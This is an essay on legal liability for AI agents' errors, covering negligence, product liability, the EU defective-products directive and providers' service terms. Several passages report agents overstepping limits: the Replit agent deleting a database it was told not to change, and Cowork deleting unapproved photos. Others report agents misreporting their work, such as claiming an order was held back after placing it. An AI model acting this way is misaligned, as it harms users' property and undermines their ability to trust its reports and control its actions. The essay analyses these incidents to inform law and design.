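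*SEAM* (2026) describes an agent that booked a 40°C spa session for a guest, Mei Lin, despite a warning against anything above 38°C for her, and then reported the booking as done. In another run, an agent told the user it had held off on confirming an order because of a safety concern, although it had already placed the order.

Given results like these, a provider would struggle to argue in December 2026 that it couldn't foresee an agent making a booking based on a guess about what the user meant. The studies do not show how often real users lose money this way, which a court would also want to know.

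### What one question is worth

American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was away. A person should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss.

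Suppose 2% of users who write "three nights, around $200" mean the total, as in version 1, and each of them loses $400. The expected loss is 0.02 × $400, or $8 per booking. If a question takes 30 seconds to answer and the user's time is worth $30 an hour, asking costs 25 cents. The agent should ask, even if the answer prevents only half the errors.

The 2% is invented, but the result doesn't depend much on it. At 25 cents a question, asking is worthwhile if more than one user in 1,600 means the total. The provider also has to build the question into its product, but it can spread that cost over millions of bookings.

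Delay can change whether asking is worthwhile. If there is a 10% chance that the room will sell while the agent waits, and the next room costs $100 more, waiting adds an expected $10 to the burden of asking. That is more than the $8 the question could save, so a careful agent might book a refundable room and ask afterwards.

The formula also shows why an agent shouldn't ask about everything. A hotel booking might leave twenty details open, including the floor, the type of bed and the time of breakfast. If guessing at one of them has a one in a thousand chance of causing a $10 disappointment, asking about it saves an average of one cent and costs 25 cents. Nineteen such questions would waste almost $5 of the user's time.

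### When users stop reading

When an agent asks too many questions, the useful ones also become less effective. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 97% of its permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a vendor replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

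If hotel users were equally inattentive, a prompt that could save $8 would save about $1.09 at a 13.6% detection rate and 40 cents at 5%. Anthropic had an interest in these results because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment and had less to lose than someone spending their own money.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of 16 people who use AI agents, found that only three read permission prompts carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. Mostly, users had approved everything in advance, but sometimes the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect.

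*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested an alternative in which users write standing rules for their agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the study's 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The standing rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or having a model review them, and a human had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

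People seem to pay more attention when the agent presents something they can judge. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent proposed, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A request to approve "Three nights in Boston, $600 total, non-refundable" is closer to a plan than to a computer command. An open question such as "Which city is the conference in?" is better, because the user can't answer it by clicking "Allow".

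The timing of a clarification also matters. If an agent is booking a hotel, asking which city the user meant helps little after it has paid. In one set of tasks where the goal was unclear, Gulati and colleagues supplied the missing information at different stages. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 78% when the information arrived 10% of the way through, but 39% when it arrived at 70%, about the same as with no clarification. When models decided for themselves when to ask, their first question came on average 43% to 50% of the way through the work.

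Telling a model to ask more is not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing detail. They trained models with separate rewards for choosing when to ask and for asking something useful. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that extra questions on programming tasks often brought no improvement or made the results worse.

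A careful provider would have its agent look up whatever it can and ask early about the few gaps that could lead to expensive mistakes, but not about minor details such as breakfast time. The agent would also show the user a short summary before making a payment the user can't reverse.

### The Reasonable Agent standard

Yao proposes a more specific test, the "Reasonable Agent" standard, which would require a developer to build four protections into an agent:

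- **Confirmation steps.** The agent gets the user's approval before any high-risk act, including a financially significant one.
- **Stated uncertainty.** When the agent recommends something the user may rely on, it shows its sources, its confidence and any doubts.
- **Checks while running.** The agent periodically verifies that its work still fits the user's goals, for example by renewing limited permissions or having a separate program review its actions.
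- **Logs.** The company that controls the interaction log keeps it in a form that reveals tampering.

Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already have approval systems, but these respond to technical risks, such as running a command. The standard would extend them to legally important steps, such as committing the user to a large payment. It requires checks in proportion to the risk, not perfect checks.

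These features appeal to a court because they are easy to verify. A judge can find out whether an agent had a confirmation step without understanding how a language model works. But having such a feature doesn't guarantee that it protects anyone. If an agent requested approval for every click, its users would soon stop reading the requests. Yao acknowledges that users may grow used to the prompts and that the standard needs testing.

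Courts should therefore treat the four protections as evidence of care and still ask whether they worked well enough. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports Frankfurt Kurnit's warning that conduct considered reasonable today may look negligent once industry standards harden. A provider also can't rely on a low industry standard, because courts may expect more than other companies do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although most tugboats had none.

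### Judging the agent's conduct or the company's

Ayres and Balkin (2024) point out in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that many legal rules depend on intent, but AI programs have no intentions in the human sense. They therefore argue that the law should judge these programs by objective standards, such as reasonable care. In practice, the standard applies to the people and companies that design, deploy and use the programs, and they should not be able to lower their duty of care by replacing a human agent with software.

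Negligence already uses an objective standard and does not require intent, so the proposal makes a difference mainly when a careful company's system makes an isolated mistake. If a human travel agent overlooks a client's calendar once, that can be negligent, and the employer is generally liable even if it trained the employee well. A software provider whose system made the same mistake could argue that it tested the system thoroughly and that no system is perfect.

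If the court compares the agent's conduct with that of a careful human, the provider may lose despite the testing. If it examines only the company's design and testing, the user has to prove a fault in them, which is expensive for a $600 claim. Comparing the agent with a careful human gives users the protection they would have had from a human travel agent. It also comes close to liability without fault, because every system will sometimes do something a careful person would not. A court not ready to go that far could treat the mistake as evidence of poor design and expect the provider to explain it.

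### The user's share of the fault

Most American states reduce a claimant's damages by the claimant's share of the fault, a rule called comparative fault. A user who was 25% responsible for a $600 loss would recover $450. California applies the reduction no matter how large the share is, so a user who was 60% responsible would recover $240. Many other states would give that user nothing, and a few, including Maryland and Virginia, can deny damages to a claimant who was even slightly careless.

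The Hand formula applies to users as well. In *Carroll Towing* itself, Judge Hand used it to assess the barge owner, who was seeking compensation, and reduced the award because the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours. In version 1, the user could have avoided an expected loss of $8 by typing "in total", which takes about two seconds.

People rarely notice a second meaning in their own words, so a user who gives an ambiguous instruction may be less careless than they look. A provider also invites short instructions when it sells an agent that understands ordinary language. Courts should therefore assign the user little or no fault for ordinary vagueness, but more if the agent pointed out the ambiguity and the user ignored it.

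Switching off approvals is a more deliberate choice. If the user's waiver is informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, Yao would let it increase the user's share of the fault or support a defence that the user accepted the risk. A user who reads "this agent may spend up to $1,000 on non-refundable bookings without asking" and agrees to it has made such a choice. Yao would not extend this to blanket permission for every act with legal consequences.

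The provider's design can weaken the defence that the user switched off a safeguard. Anthropic found that 62% of its coding agent's users had at some point skipped permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about commands. A provider with figures like these can foresee that users will disable a tiresome safeguard. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference. If the provider makes fewer prompts the default, as Anthropic did for many subscribers in August 2026, a user who keeps the default hasn't switched off a safeguard.

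### California's rule on autonomy

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a provider from arguing, as a standalone defence, that nobody was at fault because the agent acted on its own.

AB 316 covers users and deployers as well as providers. If a hotel sued the user over a booking, the user couldn't defend the claim just by saying that the software chose the room. But the statute preserves other defences, including evidence about foreseeability, causation and the fault of other people. A provider can still argue that the user left an old conference in the calendar. The statute also doesn't create a duty of care, so it doesn't give a claim to someone who had none before.

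### The economic loss rule

Pure economic loss is financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. The *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Liability for Economic Harm* (American Law Institute, 2020) recognises no general duty to avoid causing such loss by accident. It also excludes negligence claims between parties to a contract for economic loss caused by careless performance of that contract. Lawyers call this the economic loss rule, and its scope varies between states.

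One reason for the rule is that people with a contract can decide who bears a financial risk, and a negligence claim would let one of them avoid what they agreed to. Another is that financial losses spread easily. If an agent's error leaves a room empty, the hotel loses a sale, the restaurant next door loses a customer, and the taxi driver loses a fare. Some losses are also gains for someone else. In version 1, much of the $400 that the user didn't want to spend went to the hotel.

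The rule is a serious obstacle for users because nearly all of them have a contract with the provider through its service terms. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), the California Supreme Court rejected a borrower's claim that his bank had carelessly handled his request to change his loans. The dispute arose from the loan contracts, and the bank owed him no separate tort duty to protect him from financial loss.

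There are several exceptions:

| Exception | When it can apply | Whether it helps in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | The error injures someone or damages other property | No, because the user lost only money |
| Professional services | A professional, such as a lawyer or accountant, serves a client carelessly | Probably not, because AI agents have no recognised professional standard |
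| Negligent misrepresentation | A business carelessly gives false information and someone relies on it | Probably not, because the agent paid before it told the user anything |
| Special relationship | A court finds a duty that does not depend on the contract | Possibly, if the provider agreed to act as the user's own agent |

The physical harm exception would cover Mei Lin's spa session if the heat injured her. It is less clear whether it would cover files deleted by an agent that misread an instruction, because courts disagree about whether lost data is damaged property.

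The result can also vary by jurisdiction. In *Tiara Condominium Association v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), the Florida Supreme Court confined the economic loss rule to product liability cases. A Florida user who could show that the provider supplied a service might therefore avoid the rule, but would still need to prove that the provider owed a duty separate from the contract. English courts generally do not award negligence damages for pure economic loss, but they make an exception where the defendant assumed responsibility to the claimant for the task.

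The rule makes more sense between two companies that negotiated their contract than between a provider and a consumer who clicked "I agree" and had no real chance to bargain over who would pay for a misread calendar. Courts still commonly apply the rule to standard terms, and a user should not expect an exception just because the terms were one-sided.

### The room in the wrong city

Setting aside the type of loss, the user in version 2 has a good case against the provider. The message didn't name a city, and tests had already shown that agents act on guesses and overlook information they have. Reading a connected calendar costs the provider a fraction of a cent and takes none of the user's time. With $600 at stake, even a one in ten thousand chance of choosing the wrong city gives an expected loss of six cents, which is more than the check costs. If the provider keeps the calendar closed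 for privacy, it can have the agent ask for the city instead.

Causation is also fairly simple, because the agent would have found the right city by checking the calendar or asking the user. A provider might cite the evidence that people click through prompts, but that evidence doesn't help much when the missing precaution was a question the user couldn't answer with a click.

The user's damages would be the $600, less any refund and anything they could reasonably have saved by cancelling in time. Leaving out the city was slightly careless, but the user had given the agent the calendar for details like this. A court might reduce the award by 10%, to $540, or not at all. If the user had left an old conference in the calendar and the agent followed it, most of the fault would be the user's. The provider might not be at fault at all, unless a careful agent would have noticed the entry was out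 of date or shown the user the city before paying.

In most states, though, the economic loss rule would probably defeat the claim before a court reached these calculations. The user would have to rely on the contract with the provider or, if the software counts as a defective product, on product liability, which also limits recovery for financial loss.

If agency law releases the user from the booking and the hotel can't resell the room, the hotel's loss is also purely financial. Although the hotel has no contract with the provider, it still needs an exception to the general rule. California sometimes allows a claim without a contract if the defendant's work was meant to affect the claimant in particular. In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant that lost business because of delays in renovating its premises could sue the contractor, although the contractor's agreement was with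 the landlord. The comparison is weak because a provider doesn't design its agent for the benefit of one hotel.

A guest who books through a hotel chain's own AI has a better chance of recovering the loss. Suppose the chain's agent tells the guest that a room is "near the conference" when it is in another city, and the guest pays because of that statement. The guest could sue the chain, as deployer, for negligent misrepresentation. A court that follows the American Law Institute might apply contract law instead, because the statement helped bring about the contract between the guest and the chain. Contract law would often let the guest cancel a booking made in reliance on an important false statement, even if the chain had taken reasonable care.

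## Product liability: when a misreading is a defect

A user whose negligence claim fails may argue instead that the agent was a defective product. Product liability makes suppliers pay for harm that defective products cause, often without proof of carelessness. The user must show that an AI agent is a product, that a defect caused the misreading, and that the law compensates the kind of loss suffered. That last requirement is the main obstacle in all three hotel bookings, but may not be when an agent destroys someone's files.

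### Whether an AI agent is a product in American law

American product liability developed around physical goods. The American Law Institute's 1998 *Restatement* on the subject defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption. It also includes other things, such as electricity, if they are distributed and used in a similar way. Software is intangible, and an AI agent looks more like a service because the provider usually runs it on its own servers and sells access.

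Courts have also distinguished products from information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people fell seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones to eat. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book are not a product, but suggested that software that fails to produce its intended result might be one. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another federal appeals court held that a program for assessing the risk of releasing criminal defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

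A more recent ruling favours users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. The ruling was preliminary, and no appeals court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

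The distinction in *Garcia* should help the user of a booking agent. In version 1, the user complains that the software paid without first showing the total, which concerns how the software works and not an opinion it expressed. Frankfurt Kurnit expects users to argue that an agent is defectively designed if it lacks guardrails or takes high-stakes actions without human approval, but thinks only some claims about agents may fit product liability.

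The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defective ones. The bill's definition of harm includes financial injury, so it could cover an overpayment that ordinary product liability does not.

### The European Directive

EU law is clearer because the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product, whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud. The Directive treats AI developers as manufacturers. It does not count information as a product, and it excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

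More than one company can be liable. A travel firm that sells an agent under its own brand counts as a manufacturer even if the agent runs on another firm's model. If the model is a defective component that makes the agent defective, the injured person can claim the full amount from either company. If a manufacturer is based outside the EU, the injured person can also claim from the importer. These rules reduce the "many hands" problem because the injured person doesn't have to work out what each company contributed before suing.

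The Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. An agent launched in early 2026 could come under the new rules after an update, because the preamble treats a substantially modified product as entering the market when it is modified. A modification can be substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's purpose or performance in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. Giving a search assistant the power to delete files might qualify, but a routine correction would not.

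A directive requires member states to change their own laws, and a user can't normally rely on it directly against a company. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses et al., 2025, updated August 2026) reports that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted the necessary laws and eight other states, including Germany, had published bills. Germany's parliament passed its bill on 8 October, and the new act covers apps, cloud services and AI systems from 9 December, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026).

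Austria is behind schedule. As of 4 December, the justice ministry's draft had finished public consultation, but the government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). If Austria misses the deadline, an Austrian user may have to rely on the old national act for a time, although courts must interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### How American courts identify a defect

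Under the 1998 *Restatement*, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. The user therefore has to describe a better agent that the provider could have built at an acceptable cost. The court weighs the effect of that change on everyone who uses the product, not only on the person who suffered the loss.

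Some states also use a consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California accepts either test. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its Supreme Court held that once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court later limited the consumer expectations test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience.

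A provider would argue that consumers have no settled expectations about language models, because few people know how they work. But most people have shopped online and expect to see the total before they pay. They also know that they can normally recover a deleted file from the bin. A court could apply those expectations to an agent without hearing evidence about the model.

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" does little to prevent the loss in version 1. A notice beside the text box stating that the agent reads hotel budgets as nightly prices would be more useful, because the user could act on it. The user must also show that a better warning would have changed what they did, which is difficult if they never read such notices.

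A warning doesn't necessarily excuse a poor design. Under the *Restatement*, a manufacturer should generally adopt a reasonable safer design even if it could warn about the risk instead. The Directive's preamble similarly states that a manufacturer cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect.

A third category, the manufacturing defect, covers an item that departs from its intended design, such as a cracked bottle. The seller is liable for it however careful the manufacturer was. Copies of a program are normally identical, so this category rarely matters for software. But suppose the agent in version 2 checks the calendar on 999 runs and skips it on the next. The user could argue that the skipped check was a manufacturing defect. The provider would reply that variable output is part of how a language model works, so the problem is one of design. The provider is probably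 right, but the user could then ask why the design let the agent pay before a simple program had confirmed that the check took place.

### When the agent's reading was reasonable

In version 1, the agent read "$200" as a nightly price, as a competent human assistant probably would have. The provider can argue that a product isn't defective when it does what a capable person would do. It can also argue that there is no better rule for reading the message, because if 2% of users mean the whole stay, an agent that assumed a total would misread the other 98%.

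The user can answer that the defect was acting on the reading without confirming it. The alternative design keeps the nightly interpretation but adds a simple confirmation step showing the $600 total, which would probably have prevented the loss. Courts also don't test other products by comparing them with a careful person. A power saw can be defective because it lacks a guard, even if a skilled carpenter would never have touched the blade.

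The user's answer is better when the payment is large and irreversible. The agent's authority to bind the user to the booking depends on whether its reading was reasonable. In a design claim, the court considers whether the provider should have let the agent act on an uncertain reading without showing it to the user, and even the best available guess can be too risky to act on.

The same reasoning doesn't make every unconfirmed guess a defect. If a booking can be cancelled at no charge, the user can easily correct the error, and users stop reading confirmation prompts when there are too many of them. A court should also be wary of hindsight, since the user who lost $400 would gladly have answered a question that would have annoyed thousands of others.

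An agent that exceeds a typed limit, as in version 3, is much easier to call defective. Ordinary consumers expect software to obey a numerical limit, and a few lines of conventional code could check the price against the $700 limit before payment.

The Directive's test is closer to a consumer-expectations test. A product is defective if it is less safe than people may fairly expect or than the law requires. The court considers how the manufacturer presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it, including careless use that is not unreasonable. Giving a short, ambiguous instruction to an agent sold as understanding ordinary language is plainly foreseeable. The claimant doesn't have to propose an alternative design, but a competitor's better product does not by itself prove a defect.

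The Directive is about safety, though, not fitness for use. An agent that often misunderstands hotel budgets may be a bad booking tool without being unsafe in the Directive's sense. The "yes" answer for version 1 is therefore weaker in Europe, even before a court considers what the user lost.

### Which losses the Directive covers

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for losses that result from death or personal injury, damage to certain property, or the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The old €500 threshold for property damage no longer applies.

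| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| The extra $400 for the hotel in version 1 | No, because it is pure economic loss |
| A burn from a spa session that an agent booked at an unsafe temperature | Yes, if a defect caused the injury |
| A laptop used for both work and private life, which an agent's settings cause to overheat | Yes, because mixed-use property counts |
| Family photographs with no backup | Yes, if nobody used them for professional purposes |
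| Family photographs that the owner can download again for free | Usually not, because there may be no material loss |
| A company's customer database | No, because companies cannot claim and professional data do not count |

The user in version 1 therefore has no claim under the Directive, even if a court decides that the agent needed a confirmation step. Nothing injured the user or damaged their property, and their bank balance is not corrupted data, since it correctly records the payment. Claims over the wrong city in version 2 and the $3,000 package in version 3 fail for the same reason. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise concludes that companies selling AI agents will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. American product liability law also generally excludes purely financial loss.

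The Directive preserves claims under national contract and negligence law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawal. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the parliament disagree about reviving separate rules. Making claims easier to prove would not help a user whose national law does not compensate the loss.

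### Fifteen years of family photographs

In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov reported that Claude Cowork, an Anthropic AI agent that works with files on the user's computer, had deleted his family's photographs. He had asked it to "organize" his wife's desktop. The agent asked permission to delete what it identified as temporary Microsoft Office files, and Davidov agreed, according to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*.

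The agent then deleted a folder of photographs. Futurism quotes a screenshot in which the agent said its script had run a deletion command on "what it thought was a separate empty folder". According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the folder held more than 15,000 pictures and the command bypassed the computer's Trash. Ordinary recovery tools failed, but Apple's support staff helped Davidov restore the files through iCloud. The public account comes mainly from Davidov, and the AI Incident Database records it as an allegation.

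The vagueness of Davidov's request explains only part of what happened. "Organize" can reasonably include clearing out temporary files, and the agent checked that reading with him, but no fair reading includes destroying the photographs. Deleting them was overreach, although it seems to have resulted from a mistake in carrying out the task rather than a misunderstanding of what he wanted.

The case also shows why a confirmation step may not be enough. Wondering About AI's *I tried using Claude Cowork to organize 2,200 files*, an undated account by a user, says Cowork requires explicit permission before it deletes anything. Davidov gave permission for one set of files, and the command removed another. A better design would have compared the folder in the command with the files the user had approved, checked that a supposedly empty folder was empty, or moved everything to the Trash. Each of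 these safeguards is easy to add, and the Trash protects the user even when the other checks fail.

How Anthropic presented the product supports the same conclusion. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026), the examples at Cowork's launch included organising a messy downloads folder by renaming its files. Tidying was thus an advertised use, and a consumer would expect it to rename files, not delete them. Anthropic could answer that Davidov gave the agent access to important files and approved a deletion. That might reduce his damages in an American court, but it is a weak answer to the claim of defect, because he did not approve this deletion.

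The Directive would not apply to Davidov, because he lives in California and Anthropic launched Cowork months before the Directive's starting date. Suppose the same thing happens in 2027 to a couple in Germany who use a newly launched agent. The wife owns the photographs, so she is the injured person, even though her husband typed the request. The provider could reduce what it owes her by proving that she was at fault, for example by ignoring a warning to make backups. Her husband's careless click would not count against her unless the law made her responsible for him.

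Her compensation might still be small. If she can restore the pictures at no cost, as Davidov could, she may have no material loss. If she has to pay a recovery firm, she can claim that cost. If the pictures cannot be recovered, their value to the family is largely non-material, and the Directive leaves compensation for such losses to national law. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's draft applied general civil-law principles, which mostly reserve such damages for injury to a person's body, health, freedom or sexual self-determination.

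Some American courts are more generous about irreplaceable family records. In *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co.* (1979), a shop and a film processor lost a family's home movies, and the Washington Supreme Court upheld a $7,500 award for the movies' actual value to the owners. *Mieske* was not a product liability case, and a user would first have to persuade the court that deleted data are property.

The Directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, even if the data has a private use too. If the wife had used some of the photographs to advertise a business, the Directive would not cover those files, even if she also kept them as family memories. Other property, such as a laptop, is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work. The European Parliament and Council justify the stricter rule for data by the risk of too many lawsuits, which is understandable for company records but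 harsh for someone who keeps private and work files in the same folder.

### A database that nobody was supposed to change

In July 2025, seven months before Davidov's loss, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that he could not restore the data, but he later did. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced automatic separation of test and live databases.

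Lemkin's instruction was unambiguous, so the deletion was overreach from the first command. This makes a design defect easier to prove than in Davidov's case, where the provider can at least point to an approved deletion. The separation Replit introduced is also evidence that a safer design was feasible, although American courts generally don't admit later repairs to prove that the original product was defective.

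Under the Directive, however, Lemkin would have had a worse claim than the German couple, because the database was professional data. A clear prohibition doesn't help a business user recover under the Directive, while a private user who gave a vague instruction to tidy a desktop may recover the full cost of restoring files. A firm in Lemkin's position has to rely on its contract with the provider.

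### Proving what went wrong

A claimant under the Directive must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This could be difficult for the German couple because the provider holds the agent's logs and knows how it chooses commands. The Directive helps them in several steps.

The wife first presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the original request, the approval message and a record of the missing folder. The court must then order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the provider to present technical material in an understandable form. The provider can also ask the wife for evidence, for example about her backups, if it shows that it needs this evidence to defend itself.

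If the provider fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. This is a stronger remedy than an American federal court would usually give for lost electronic records, because the wife would not have to prove that the provider meant to deprive her of them. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, including a legal requirement to keep logs. It does the same if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use, and the Directive's preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. An agent that empties a photo folder while deleting temporary files is fairly similar.

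If she establishes a defect and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI works. The provider can rebut each presumption, perhaps with a log showing that someone else deleted the folder.

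These rules would do little to help a claimant if the misreading was reasonable. Booking three nights at $200 each is not an obvious malfunction, and full disclosure might only show that the agent understood the message as most people would.

National laws also differ on disclosure. Freeman and colleagues report that Denmark's draft law lets courts order a company to create new documents from existing information, which could include a readable timeline of an agent's commands. Finland's approach limits orders to how a company presents existing evidence and does not allow fines for refusing, so a company's main incentive to cooperate is the presumption of defect.

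A provider can avoid liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect while the provider controlled the product. Most of the national laws and bills that Freeman and colleagues examined keep this defence, but Finland's does not. The defence would be hard to use for a deletion error after the widely reported incidents of 2025 and 2026. A provider also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect first appeared in a later update that it controlled.

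The Directive also bars a provider from using its service terms to exclude or cap this liability to the injured person. This protects the owner of the photographs but not the hotel user, whose $400 claim depends on other law and may be subject to any valid limits in the terms.

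## What service terms and insurance do to the loss

A user whose agent makes a bad booking nearly always has a contract with the provider, because they accepted its service terms when they opened the account. Those terms can take away a claim that negligence or contract law would otherwise allow. Large providers use them to leave most of the loss with the user, and few insurance policies cover that loss.

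### What users agree to

OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can buy things with a user's payment card. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, makes the user responsible for a Dot's actions and for transactions on the user's behalf. The user must give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, review what the agent does, monitor their accounts and promptly report any payment error to the bank or payment company. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to online terms, dates the first version of these duties to 30 September 2026.

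A user who meets all these duties is still responsible for the purchases. In version 3, "never spend more than $700" is a clear instruction and an appropriate limit, but OpenAI makes no exception for an agent that ignores it. The user could argue that an agent is not acting "on your behalf" when it breaks a typed limit. California law governs OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026). Courts there can read unclear wording against the company that wrote it, much as the old agency cases read ambiguous orders against the person who gave them.

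Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), in force from 8 October 2025, the user is responsible for "all Actions" and accepts that these may not "operate as you intended". The user also agrees not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. This requirement makes sense for a written answer but not for a purchase, because the user can check a purchase in time only if the agent asks before paying. The wording is fairly new, as Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024) for European customers covered prompts and outputs but did not mention actions.

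Google (2026) has no similar clause about agents in its general US terms, effective 30 July. It makes users responsible for what they do with their accounts and accepts liability only for its own breaches of its terms.

None of these clauses helps the hotel against the user, because the hotel is not a party to the service terms and never saw them.

The terms could still affect a claim by the hotel against the provider. Anthropic requires consumers to cover its losses from claims related to their use of its agent, while OpenAI and Google ask this only of business users. If a court or legislature made providers liable to sellers when an agent breaks a typed limit, Anthropic could try to recover the money from the user who set the limit. A law creating such liability would therefore need to bar this kind of indemnity.

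### How much a provider will pay

All three companies supply their consumer services "as is", without promising that the services will suit the user's purpose. The companies also exclude liability for indirect losses and cap any damages they owe.

| Provider | Cap on damages | Cap for a user who has paid $20 a month for a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or 12 months' fees for the service, whichever is greater | $240 |
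| Anthropic | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is greater | $120 |
| Google | $200 or 12 months' fees for the service, whichever is greater | $240 |

Anthropic also excludes liability for direct losses as far as the law allows, so it could argue that it owes nothing. Google does not limit its liability for gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

OpenAI's terms send most disputes to arbitration. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and they can always use small claims court. Small claims court is the practical choice for a loss of $400 or $3,000 because people can use it without a lawyer.

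OpenAI's ban on class actions could matter more than the arbitration rule, because a user with an individual claim would have to pay alone for expert evidence that thousands of users could fund together in a class action. OpenAI's terms do provide for batches of up to 50 claims when the same lawyers bring at least 25 similar ones, which would spread some of the expense.

### What businesses get

Business customers don't always get better terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates to June 2025, generally limits each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that spends $500,000 a year has a $500,000 cap, but a new customer that has paid $50 can recover no more than $50, because the business terms have no $100 minimum.

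Anthropic also excludes lost profits, lost data and the cost of buying substitute services. If version 2 happened to a business traveller, the traveller's firm could not claim the price of a second room in the right city. Anthropic leaves the customer to decide where a person should review the output. It will defend a paying customer against a claim that using the service infringes someone's intellectual property, but not against a hotel suing over an unwanted booking.

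In its Services Agreement of May 2025, OpenAI warranted to businesses, but not to consumers, that its services would match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation said that an agent would obey a spending limit, OpenAI would be in breach if the agent exceeded it. The warranty protects businesses less when they use new products, because OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services.

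OpenAI also caps business claims at 12 months' fees, except where it was grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* records the same exceptions in the version dated 1 January 2026, which also excludes indirect losses on both sides.

A large customer may negotiate better terms. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that businesses can ask vendors to indemnify them for an agent's unauthorised conduct, but vendors are likely to insist on human oversight in return. Such a deal does not bind consumers, so a guest misled by a hotel's chatbot can still sue the hotel.

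### When an American court may set the terms aside

American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term. In California, the user must show both that the contract was made unfairly, for example because they had no chance to negotiate, and that the term itself is unreasonably one-sided. A stronger showing on one point reduces what the user must show on the other. Standard terms accepted with one click usually meet the first requirement to some degree, so the dispute is likely to be about whether the term is too one-sided.

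The doctrine sometimes protects businesses too. In *A & M Produce Co. v. FMC Corp.* (1982), a farming company had bought a machine that could not handle its tomato crop. The seller's pre-printed form contained a warranty disclaimer and an exclusion of consequential losses, and a California appeal court refused to enforce either clause.

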